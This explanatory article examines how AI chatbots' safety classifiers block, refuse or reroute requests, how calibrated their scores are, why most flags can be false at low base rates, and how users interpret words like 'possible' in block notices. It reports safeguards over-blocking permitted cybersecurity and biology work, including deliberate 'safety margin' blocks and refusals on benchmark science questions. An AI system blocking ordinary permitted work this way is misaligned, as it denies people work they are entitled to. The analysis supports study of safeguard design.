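# How AI systems can tell users that a refusal or block rests on an uncertain judgment

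## How AI systems refuse or block requests, and what they tell users

Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to users' requests. The companies behind them prohibit some uses, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and use software to enforce these rules. Part of that software is a classifier, a model that scores how closely a request or an answer resembles prohibited content. Because resemblance is an imperfect guide, classifiers also flag some permitted requests, which engineers call false positives. Users often cannot tell whether a request was blocked because it broke a rule or because the classifier made a mistake. What the company should tell them about that doubt is a question of both design and psychology, because it depends on how people interpret words like "possible"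 and how an admission of error affects their trust.

Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". This request could come from a maintainer who wants to patch a program or an intruder who wants to break into it.

### From request to notice

Suppose an engineer has patched a flaw in her company's web server. She asks Claude Fable 5.1, a highly capable Anthropic model, to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to check whether the patch works. Security staff do this routinely and call it exploit validation. Anthropic lets all users of its general models review code and search their own source code for vulnerabilities, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation and malware analysis.

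Classifiers run on every request to Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They check everything the model reads, including the latest message, stored memory, attached files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a classifier.

The classifier produces a score, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold someone has chosen. Anthropic's responses to developers don't include a score, but Google's documentation shows some examples. One sample in Google's *Safety and content filters* instructs a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter rates the answer 0.72 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and both ratings count as "medium". It blocks the answer because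 the sample sets the threshold at "low and above". If the developer had chosen "only high", the filter would have let the same answer through.

When a cybersecurity classifier flags the engineer's request to Fable 5.1, the Claude app runs it again on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic's stated reason, which it gives for biology requests, is that a less capable model cannot give a malicious user as much help. The engineer sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus unless she switches back. If she has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and she can edit her message or send it to a weaker model herself. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the second attempt may fail too.

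When a developer uses the model through the API, the interface by which other companies' programs send it requests, no switch happens unless the developer has arranged it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer's program receives a response marked as successful that contains no answer, along with a field naming the policy area ("cyber") and a sentence of explanation. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and the developer should then discard the partial answer. The developer decides what the end user sees.

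### Refusals, blocks, fallbacks and restricted accounts

The engineer met a block followed by a fallback. A block happens when a separate classifier stops a request or answer, regardless of what the language model would have written. A fallback passes the blocked request to a different, usually less capable, model. A refusal comes from the language model itself, which declines in its own words. Anthropic's API blurs this distinction by labelling a classifier's block "refusal". OpenAI's troubleshooting page for approved security users is clearer. It separates system-level messages that "block, slow, or reroute a request" from model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. The difference affects what a company can tell users about doubt, because a model writes its refusal for the specific request, while a block normally comes with a prewritten message.

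Whether a block leads to a fallback depends on the model and the policy area. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that on Opus 5.5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without falling back to another model. In April 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rerouted high-risk requests to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced an intermediate step in which the answer waits while a further automated check runs, and then either continues or does not appear. During the wait, the system may offer the user an optional retry on a faster, weaker model.

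A fallback is easier to miss than a block because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, but changed this practice in June 2026 amid a backlash that Fortune (2026) covered. It now promises to notify users of every fallback in its apps. In the API, however, a fallback can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, with no fallback marker on those turns. To detect the switch, a developer has to check the field that names the model and the usage record.

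Account-level restrictions apply to a person or an organisation. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds of suspicious activity can temporarily lose access to the models concerned. The whole organisation can lose access if the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier. As a milder restriction, OpenAI may temporarily run an extra check on every request from a flagged account, including requests unrelated to security or biology. A mistaken restriction of either kind also stops or delays work that no classifier would have flagged. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had shut off his platform's access altogether. He was confident that the platform had broken no rule, but mentioned that medical students using it might upload study material full of explicit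 medical terms. He argued that if something was wrong with one request, the service should deny that request.

### Four things a notice can disclose

A notice is the text, label or field by which a user or developer learns of a refusal, block or fallback. A company can disclose four things in it:

1. that the system stopped something;
2. which policy area was involved;
3. that the judgment was automated and can be wrong;
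4. how likely this particular judgment is to be wrong.

Anthropic's API reports that a request was blocked and which policy area the block falls under. Going by the sample Anthropic gives developers, the explanation for the engineer's exploit would read, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." When a block matches no named category, both the category and the explanation are empty.

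The "could" in that sentence refers to the possible harm and doesn't admit any doubt about the block. A working exploit could enable harm whoever asks for it, so the sentence would be true even if the classifier never made a mistake. The engineer is unsure whether her request is the kind that Anthropic means to stop, and the explanation doesn't address that. Anthropic does address it in the documentation, in the table that defines the categories: "Benign cybersecurity work can also trigger this category." Similar sentences accompany the entries for biology, the development of AI models and general harms, but not the one for extracting the model's reasoning. A developer who opens that page learns that the block may be a mistake, but the developer's customer sees at most the explanation, which doesn't mention this.

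Anthropic warns that the explanation's text may change, and an earlier sample was much harsher. *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a June 2026 page in Amazon Web Services' documentation, shows the same field with wording that presents the violation as certain: the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content".

A hedge can also express uncertainty about the judgment itself. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes blocking requests that "may indicate" prohibited or high-risk use, and the notice that Alvarez received from Azure referred to "behavior that may violate our content policy". In both cases, "may" concerns whether the classifier was right. Because the grammar is nearly the same as in "could enable cyber harm", a hurried reader would have trouble noticing that the uncertainty is now about the judgment.

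OpenAI's banner about "possible cybersecurity risk" is harder to interpret. A May 2026 post on bubbles.town records one version, "This content was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", which appeared while the writer was building a script to detect malware. "Possible" could mean that it was uncertain whether the script was risky at all, or it could just repeat the idea, already present in "risk", that such a script might lead to harm. Nothing else in the banner shows which meaning is intended.

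By mid-2026 OpenAI described that banner as older wording that still appeared in some models and app versions. With the newer wording, users see a notice that a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time", and if the check fails they see "This content can't be shown". This version drops the hedge and doesn't name the policy area. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, on OpenAI's user forum, csernab quotes a fuller version for biology, which mentions "biological research and applications that could pose safety risks". Here again, "could" applies to the harm rather than to the system's judgment. csernab got the message while debugging code and summarising search results. When OpenAI blocks an API request on security grounds, the developer gets the error code cyber_policy.

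OpenAI's help and developer pages include caveats that the messages themselves omit. In a help article, the company explains that the notices come from automated systems and that seeing one does not by itself mean it has found a violation. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later version of the same article, keeps that assurance for the extra checks. On the developer page, OpenAI writes that its systems are "still being calibrated" (meaning adjusted) and may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

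The same division appears with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* acknowledges that the filters sometimes flag normal content by mistake, and lists harmless triggers such as the long strings of characters that programmers use to label versions of their code. Users learn this only if they look for an explanation after getting an error message.

Unlike other notices, one in the Claude app has told users that a flagged message may be harmless. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a reporter asked it how misinformation about cancer spreads online, and the app switched to Opus 4.8. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reproduced the notice, which explained that the safety measures flag messages on most cybersecurity or biology topics and added: "They may flag safe, normal content as well."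 The notice did not give the odds of error. The wording also varied at the time. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes a shorter message, which said that safety measures "flagged this message for cybersecurity or biology topics".

Google comes closest to disclosing the probability behind a block, though mostly to developers. The standard error in Google's *Safety settings* is only "Request blocked due to safety violations (harmful content)." In AI Studio, Google's workbench for trying out its models, a developer who holds the pointer over "Content blocked" sees the category and the probability that the filter assigned. The Google Cloud version of the API returns separate ratings for probability and severity. In one sample, the filter blocks an answer as dangerous content with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score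 of 0.43. The two scores separate how sure the filter is from how bad the harm would be, which the phrase "could enable cyber harm" does not. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for probability than "The robot slashed me up," although many people would find the second sentence more severe.

A score of 0.95 means a one-in-twenty chance of error only if content with that score turns out to be harmful nineteen times in twenty, which cannot be determined from the score alone. The engineer also might not see a score. Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default in its recent models, and it handles cyberattacks through built-in protections that, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, developers cannot modify or switch off.

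| Notice | The stop | Policy area | Automated and fallible | Odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API explanation and category | Yes | Usually | In the documentation only | No |
| Business Insider's copy of the Claude app notice, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, broadly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, older "possible cybersecurity risk" banner | Reports a flag | Yes | Ambiguous; clear on the help page | No |
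| OpenAI, "This content can't be shown" | Yes | Only in a fuller version | On the help page only | No |
| OpenAI, API error code | Yes | Yes | On the developer page only | No |
| Google, Gemini API error | Yes | "Harmful content" | No | No |
| Google, Cloud API safety ratings | Yes | Yes | Implied by the score | A score, not an error rate |

Companies publish only averages and comparisons about how often their safeguards make mistakes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks. When it redeployed the model with a new cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company has since stated that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are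 lowest for biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning, a list that does not include cybersecurity. The engineer cannot work out from this ranking how likely it is that her own request was blocked by mistake. She would need to know at least what share of flagged requests like hers are actually prohibited.

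## What can be uncertain when a classifier blocks a request

Suppose the engineer asks Anthropic how sure its system was that it should block her exploit request. "How sure" could refer to any of five things, and if a notice mentions uncertainty without specifying which, she has to guess.

- The raw score is the number the classifier gave her request.
- The calibrated probability is the chance that her request is prohibited, based on how often requests with the same score really are.
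- The error rates describe the system as a whole: what share of permitted requests it flags and what share of prohibited ones it misses.
- Disagreement about the rule arises when informed people read the same request and differ over whether the rule covers it.
- Doubt about intent concerns what she will do with the exploit, which her words may not reveal.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the request led to it, and it can be extreme even when the probability is tiny. The adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API block content based only on probability.

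### From a score to a probability

Many classifiers are themselves language models, which researchers call guard models. A typical guard model reads a request and predicts a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Internally it gives each word a number, and a standard formula converts the two numbers into shares that add up to one:

score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Here u is the number for "unsafe" and s the number for "safe". The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability, but the formula includes no comparison with how often such requests are actually prohibited. OpenAI's documentation once said that higher moderation scores mean higher confidence but "should not be interpreted as probabilities", as quoted in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

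In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked about an image that the moderation system had flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The score alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI set a low threshold for violence or whether a score of 0.35 corresponds to a much higher chance of a violation than 35%.

Some systems combine more than one judgment instead of using a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes two stages of cybersecurity screening. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the request.

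A guard's confidence score can be used as a probability if it is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure how far a guard is from this with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are correct. The gap is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

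Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average for any guard was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even a guard that classified requests well could be poorly calibrated. On requests that attackers had disguised to get past safeguards, one guard scored 92.8% on F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful requests caught, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

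Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that compares how well a text fits the label "unsafe" with how well it fits "safe", instead of predicting the verdict directly. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest existing guards. The researchers also fed requests to several guards a few words at a time. Guards that predict the verdict directly often jumped from low confidence to near certainty when a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the request was harmless. A very high score from these guards may therefore reflect one alarming phrase.

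*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a fast guard that checks text and images had a calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after the researchers rescaled its scores with a single constant. Such a guard can separate doubtful cases from clear ones. This guard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half in which it was most confident.

Calibration in one setting may not carry over to another. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy under which a guard decides only when its confidence is high and otherwise refers the case to a person or a stronger model. A version without special calibration training had unstable scores across settings and would have referred most cases. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right. On 13 datasets that the second model had not seen in training, it was good at ranking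 correct verdicts above mistaken ones. Ranking without calibration would let a company tell the engineer that her block was among its more doubtful ones, but not that it had a 30% chance of being wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong when the false positive rate is low

All these tests used public datasets, where prohibited material is far more common than it is likely to be in ordinary chatbot traffic. To see why this difference matters so much, suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are prohibited. Its classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted ones.

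| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags only one permitted request in 200. But there are 999 permitted requests for every prohibited one, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones by more than five to one. The precision is 950 / 5,945, or about 16%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer directly from the rates:

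precision = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

= (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.16

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The same classifier would have a precision of about 66% if 1% of requests were prohibited, but under 2% if only 0.01% were. At the original base rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.095% for half its flags to be right.

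The base rate also changes what a score means. Lek and colleagues convert their guard's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.95 means the evidence favours "unsafe" over "safe" by 19 to 1. In the invented traffic, the odds that a request is unsafe are 1 to 999 before the guard scores it. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 1.9% that the request is unsafe, so the request is almost surely permitted despite its high score.

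A company can correct for this if it knows its base rate, but Lek and colleagues point out that the rate is often unknown in practice. Measuring it takes a lot of work when violations are rare. In the invented example, reviewers who checked 10,000 randomly chosen requests would find only about ten prohibited ones.

The 16% precision is an average over very different requests, so even a company that knows it exactly cannot simply give it to the engineer as the chance that her own request is prohibited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800 of the 1,000 highest-scoring flagged requests are prohibited, but only 150 of the other 4,945 are. The average is still 16%, but the probability is 80% in the first group and 3% in the second. Precision may also differ between policy areas, or between new accounts and those with a long record of ordinary work. A calibrated score improves on the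 average by using what the classifier could detect in her particular request, but it leaves out anything the classifier had no access to, such as the fact that she owns the server.

### When blocking a probably permitted request makes sense

If most flags are false, the company has not necessarily set its threshold too low, because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the calibrated probability that a request is prohibited, C_fp the harm from blocking a permitted request, and C_fn the harm from letting a prohibited one through. We assume that correct decisions do no harm.

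If the company blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it lets the request through, its expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

and solving for p gives the threshold, usually written t*:

t* = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, t* is 50%, and the company should block only what is more likely than not to be prohibited. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1%. Suppose 100 requests each have a 1% chance of being prohibited. Blocking them all produces 99 false alarms on average, which is as bad as the one miss that allowing them all would produce. At any higher probability, allowing them is worse than blocking them.

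A more severe possible harm raises C_fn, which lowers the threshold for blocking, but it doesn't make the engineer any more likely to be an attacker. So a company can be right to block her even while believing that she is probably innocent.

This affects what the company can truthfully tell her in the notice. If it blocks at a 1% probability, the sentence "this appears to violate our policy" is false for a request just above the threshold, which by the company's own estimate almost certainly complies. Readers may interpret "appears" and "likely" differently, but neither word can describe a 1% chance. To be accurate, the company would have to say that it blocks many permitted requests of this kind because missing a prohibited one would be so harmful.

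Anthropic described such a policy in an August 2026 post about Fable 5's biology classifier, which blocks a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. At launch the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, which Anthropic justified on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was more capable, and acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. Neither the post nor the Fable 5.1 document gives a probability or a ratio of the harm from misuse to the harm from blocking benign requests, so outsiders can't check the numbers behind Anthropic's reasoning.

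The invented classifier makes 4,995 false flags and 950 correct ones, so blocking everything it flags is worthwhile if a miss is at least 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the company considers a miss 10 times as bad, which puts t* at about 9%. The average flagged request has a 16% chance of being prohibited, which is above that threshold, but requests in the low-scoring group have only a 3% chance. The company should let those through. Thousands of blocks can therefore be unjustified by the company's own weighting of the two errors, even when the average flagged request is above the threshold.

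The formula also implies that every request should be blocked if a miss is harmful enough compared with a false alarm. Of the 994,055 requests that the invented classifier did not flag, 50 are prohibited. If a miss did more than about 20,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, blocking all the unflagged requests too would do less harm than allowing them. An appeal to catastrophic harm can justify almost any block unless someone puts a figure on that harm and estimates its probability.

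People can also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. An engineer who loses an afternoon to one may weigh it differently from the company that blocked her. If the system falls back to a weaker model that gives her most of what she needed, the false alarm does less harm and the threshold can be lower. With the 99-to-1 ratio, halving the harm of a false alarm would lower t* from 1% to about 0.5%, as long as the fallback protects against misuse as well as a full block would.

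A company can apply a threshold of this kind only if its classifier produces a useful range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited it to a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. With scores like these, a company has almost no room to adjust the threshold, and a notice that showed users the scores would present nearly every verdict as certain.

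### Disagreement about the rule

The calculations so far assume that every request is either prohibited or permitted, and that somebody could find out which. For many rules, this is doubtful. For example, people disagree about whether a sarcastic comment counts as abuse, and more data about the comment may not settle the disagreement.

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether a classifier's confidence reflects this kind of disagreement. The study used 142,658 online comments from a public dataset that records what fraction of human raters called each comment toxic. A cheap commercial model, which Yadav doesn't name, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, with a probability for each answer. One question was whether the comment was toxic, and six were about narrower features, such as threats, insults and obscenity.

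Yadav measured uncertainty in these answers in two ways, by how close the model's main toxicity probability was to 50% and by how undecided the model was, on average, across the six narrower questions. Yadav then tested how well each measure picked out the quarter of comments that divided the raters most, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The main probability scored 0.46 and the narrower questions scored 0.75. The model was often very confident about comments that split the raters. On a random sample of ordinary comments, when the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, only 49% of raters on average agreed that the comment was toxic.

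The result reversed when the goal in choosing comments for human review was to minimize penalties for errors and reviews. Yadav set the penalty for leaving up a toxic comment at five times that for removing an acceptable one, which puts t* at 16.7%, and the penalty for human review at half that for a wrongful removal. Choosing comments by the main probability scored 0.504 (lower is better), compared with 0.542 for choosing by the narrower questions and 0.546 for choosing at random.

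Contested comments were poor candidates for review. If raters split evenly over a comment, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1, the same as the loss assigned to a review, so the review saves nothing. Review reduces the expected loss for comments near the 16.7% threshold, where the automatic decision could easily go either way. Yadav adds that the main probability did well partly by accident. The model was so overconfident that its "50%" corresponded to about 24% of raters, which is close to the threshold.

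These findings come from one model and concern toxic comments rather than requests for exploits. The advantage of the narrower questions disappeared on a second dataset of 7,599 comments about hate speech, where they scored 0.52. Raters can also split because some were careless. But the distinction between divided values and mistakes doesn't depend on the model. Yadav notes that a comment half the raters call toxic shows a division over values, which is different from a 50% chance of an objective mistake. Users could reasonably ask for a clearer rule when their request falls in an area where people's values divide, but they need a better classifier when a plainly permitted request scored too high.

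### Doubt about the user's intent

The engineer's request for a working exploit raises a different uncertainty. It can be clear what she asked for but unclear whether she is testing her own server or planning to attack someone else's. Anthropic makes the same point about biology, where people with harmful aims can present dangerous work as ordinary research. Even a well-calibrated classifier cannot determine the sender's purpose from the request alone, because an attacker could send the same words.

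A company can write its rule so that intent doesn't matter. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but blocks such searches in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code, so searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique. It blocks these searches while acknowledging that some people have innocent reasons for them.

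This changes which blocks count as mistakes. In the system card, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Blocking an innocent researcher who searches a compiled program for flaws is not a false positive under that definition, because Anthropic intended the classifier to block that use. The same is probably true of the engineer, since Anthropic lists building exploits among the requests that its safeguards are meant to redirect for general users, whatever their purpose. If she complained of being misjudged, Anthropic could reply that the block did not depend on any judgment about her.

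Anthropic does not use the term "false positive" entirely consistently. The August post on biology first describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. It later applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which the company blocks on purpose. Counting those deliberate blocks could make a large difference to any published false positive rate. A reader who sees a low rate for biology needs to know which definition was used, and that neither definition includes intentional blocks of a legitimate virologist's dual-use research.

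### Trigger rates, false positive rates and precision

The best-known figure about Fable 5's safeguards, fewer than 5% of sessions, is a trigger rate, which counts every session in which a classifier fired, whether or not the request was harmful. On the launch page, Anthropic gives the figure in the same sentence where it acknowledges that the safeguards stop some harmless requests, so a hurried reader could take 5% as the rate of mistakes. Further down the page, Anthropic restates the result, saying its early data showed no fallback at all in more than 95% of sessions.

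The invented example shows how far apart the three measures can be for one classifier:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | 5,945 flags / 1,000,000 requests | 0.59% |
| False positive rate | 4,995 false flags / 999,000 permitted requests | 0.5% |
| Precision | 950 correct flags / 5,945 flags | 16% |

A trigger rate limits how common mistaken blocks can be. If safeguards fire in fewer than 5% of sessions, then fewer than 5% of sessions can contain a mistaken block. But the trigger rate doesn't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, which could be anywhere from nearly 0% to 100%.

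A flag rate also depends on whether it counts sessions or requests, because a session can contain many requests and one flag is enough to count the whole session. If each request independently had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of 20-request sessions would contain at least one flag. A 5% session rate could therefore correspond to a per-request rate about 20 times lower.

Block rates also vary widely around the average from user to user. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 or 5.1 for cybersecurity to "expect high fallback rates". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an extreme case from independent tests of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards stopped more than a third of the questions. Exam questions aren't typical requests, but someone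 who works in biology or chemistry could be blocked at a far higher rate than the launch figure.

The launch figure is also out of date. Anthropic has since introduced the new cybersecurity classifier, and its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. That is a drop in how often requests trigger a fallback, and it doesn't show whether the remaining blocks are mostly right or mostly wrong.

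Billing is another clue to how often blocks are mistaken. Anthropic charges developers for requests blocked before any output in the three policy areas that, according to its help page, have the lowest false positive rates. Biology is one of them. Its developer documentation describes the same areas as having "low volumes of false positives", but a low volume does not imply a low rate, because a category with few permitted requests can have few false positives even if a large share of those requests are flagged. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which suggests that it is less confident about those blocks.

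The system card comes closer to a real false positive rate. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of those sessions the safeguards on different models would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The measurement covers only one kind of permitted work and relies on a language model's judgment of what is defensive. The engineer also can't use it to find the precision of a cybersecurity flag, because Anthropic would first have to estimate how much of its cybersecurity traffic is prohibited.

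## What probability words mean to the people who read them

A company that cannot say how often its flags are wrong has to express its doubt in words. The notices that the engineer might see already use words such as "may", "could" and "possible". Readers turn these words into rough probabilities, which psychologists have studied for decades. They have found that two phrases that convey nearly the same probability can lead readers to opposite conclusions.

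### How researchers measure the meaning of a word

The simplest way to find out what a probability phrase means to people is to ask them for a number. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) reports the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. They also picked the phrase that conveyed the higher probability in each of ten pairs.

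When people give a single number for a probability word, it doesn't show how vague the word is to them. One method that does, described in a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, is to ask for a best estimate along with a lower and an upper bound. Someone might answer that "likely" means 70% but could mean anything from 55% to 90%.

The other method produces a membership function, which shows how well each probability fits the word. The researcher goes through a series of probabilities and asks the participant to rate each one from 0 (does not fit at all) to 100 (fits perfectly). One reader's ratings might look like this:

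| Invented ratings | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| "Possible" | 50 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The peak is the probability that fits the word best, here 70% for "likely" and 50% for "possible". The spread is the distance between the lowest and highest probabilities that fit at all, here 40 points for "likely" and 80 for "possible". The ratings in a row don't have to add up to 100, because a word can fit 50% perfectly and 30% almost as well. The drawback is that each participant has to give many answers, as Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

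The spread measures how vague a word is to one person, while the quiz measures how much people disagree about its meaning. Vagueness and disagreement can both be large even for expressions with serious consequences. Dhami and Mandel report an average spread of about 40 points for "reasonable doubt", the doubt that should stop a jury from convicting.

### Typical values, and the trouble with "possible"

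In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated summary figures from the 5,174 sets of answers in Kucharski's data. The standard deviation in the last column measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 12.4 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 18.2 |
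| May happen | 40% | 20–60% | 17.0 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

People agree most about the middle and top of the scale. Misreading probably inflated the figure for "highly unlikely". Kucharski, who suspects that some people read it as "highly likely", removed extreme answers from his own analysis, while Thimons kept them all. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words and were mostly highly educated native speakers of English, so the general public may disagree more than the table suggests.

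Some of these values have barely changed in sixty years. Lichtenstein and Newman, in *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), asked 188 people about 41 words and phrases. Kleiter's *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* (2018) reprints their medians, which were 75% for "likely" and 16% for "unlikely". The medians for opposites didn't add up to 100%. "Quite likely" had a median of 79%, but "quite unlikely" had a median of 11% rather than 21%. A company therefore can't assume that "quite unlikely to be allowed" and "quite likely to be prohibited" mean the same to its users.

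Medical researchers have studied "possible", which Kucharski's quiz did not include on its own. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) combined six studies of how people without medical training interpret the word and found an average of 43%. The 95% confidence interval, the range that plausibly contains the true average, ran from 37% to 50%. The interval for "likely", also from six studies, was narrower, from 70% to 74%. The two words differed less in the spread of individual sample averages, which ran from 37% to 62% for "possible" and from 66% to 94% for "likely".

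Other evidence also suggests that "possible" is among the words people interpret least consistently. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which its meaning spanned 63 percentage points for some physicians. In the quiz, the similar phrases "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" had standard deviations of 17 to 18, against about 10 for "likely", and "realistic possibility" had the highest of all 19 phrases. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split almost evenly when they had to choose whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

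Part of the reason is probably that "possible", strictly speaking, covers any chance above zero, whether 1% or 90%. The reader has to guess why the writer chose it. If the writer would have used "likely" for anything above 60%, "possible" must mean less than that. Teigen similarly points out that even "possible" makes sense in an ordered list, between "likely" and "unlikely". A notice with only one such word gives the reader no list to compare it with.

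### What shifts the reading

Each person interprets probability words fairly consistently, but people differ a great deal from each other, according to reviews summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. One person may use "likely" for anything above 50% and another only for chances above 75%. Age and nationality explain little of this. In Kucharski's data, Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, and people aged 55 to 64 gave estimates about 0.97 times as high as those aged 35 to 44. Language and skill with numbers seem to matter more. Dhami and Mandel report that people reading in a second language distinguish less sharply between words for chances on the same side of 50%, and that people who are good with numbers distinguish more sharply between probability words in general.

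The same reader can also interpret a word differently in different contexts. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* raises this point about words such as "likely" in avalanche forecasts. One partial explanation is the base rate the reader has in mind. "Possible snow" suggests a higher chance in January than in July. If notices work the same way, the engineer, who knows that her colleagues send legitimate requests like hers every day, may take "possible misuse" to mean a remote chance. A new user who assumes that companies only block people who are doing something wrong may take it to mean that the company is almost sure.

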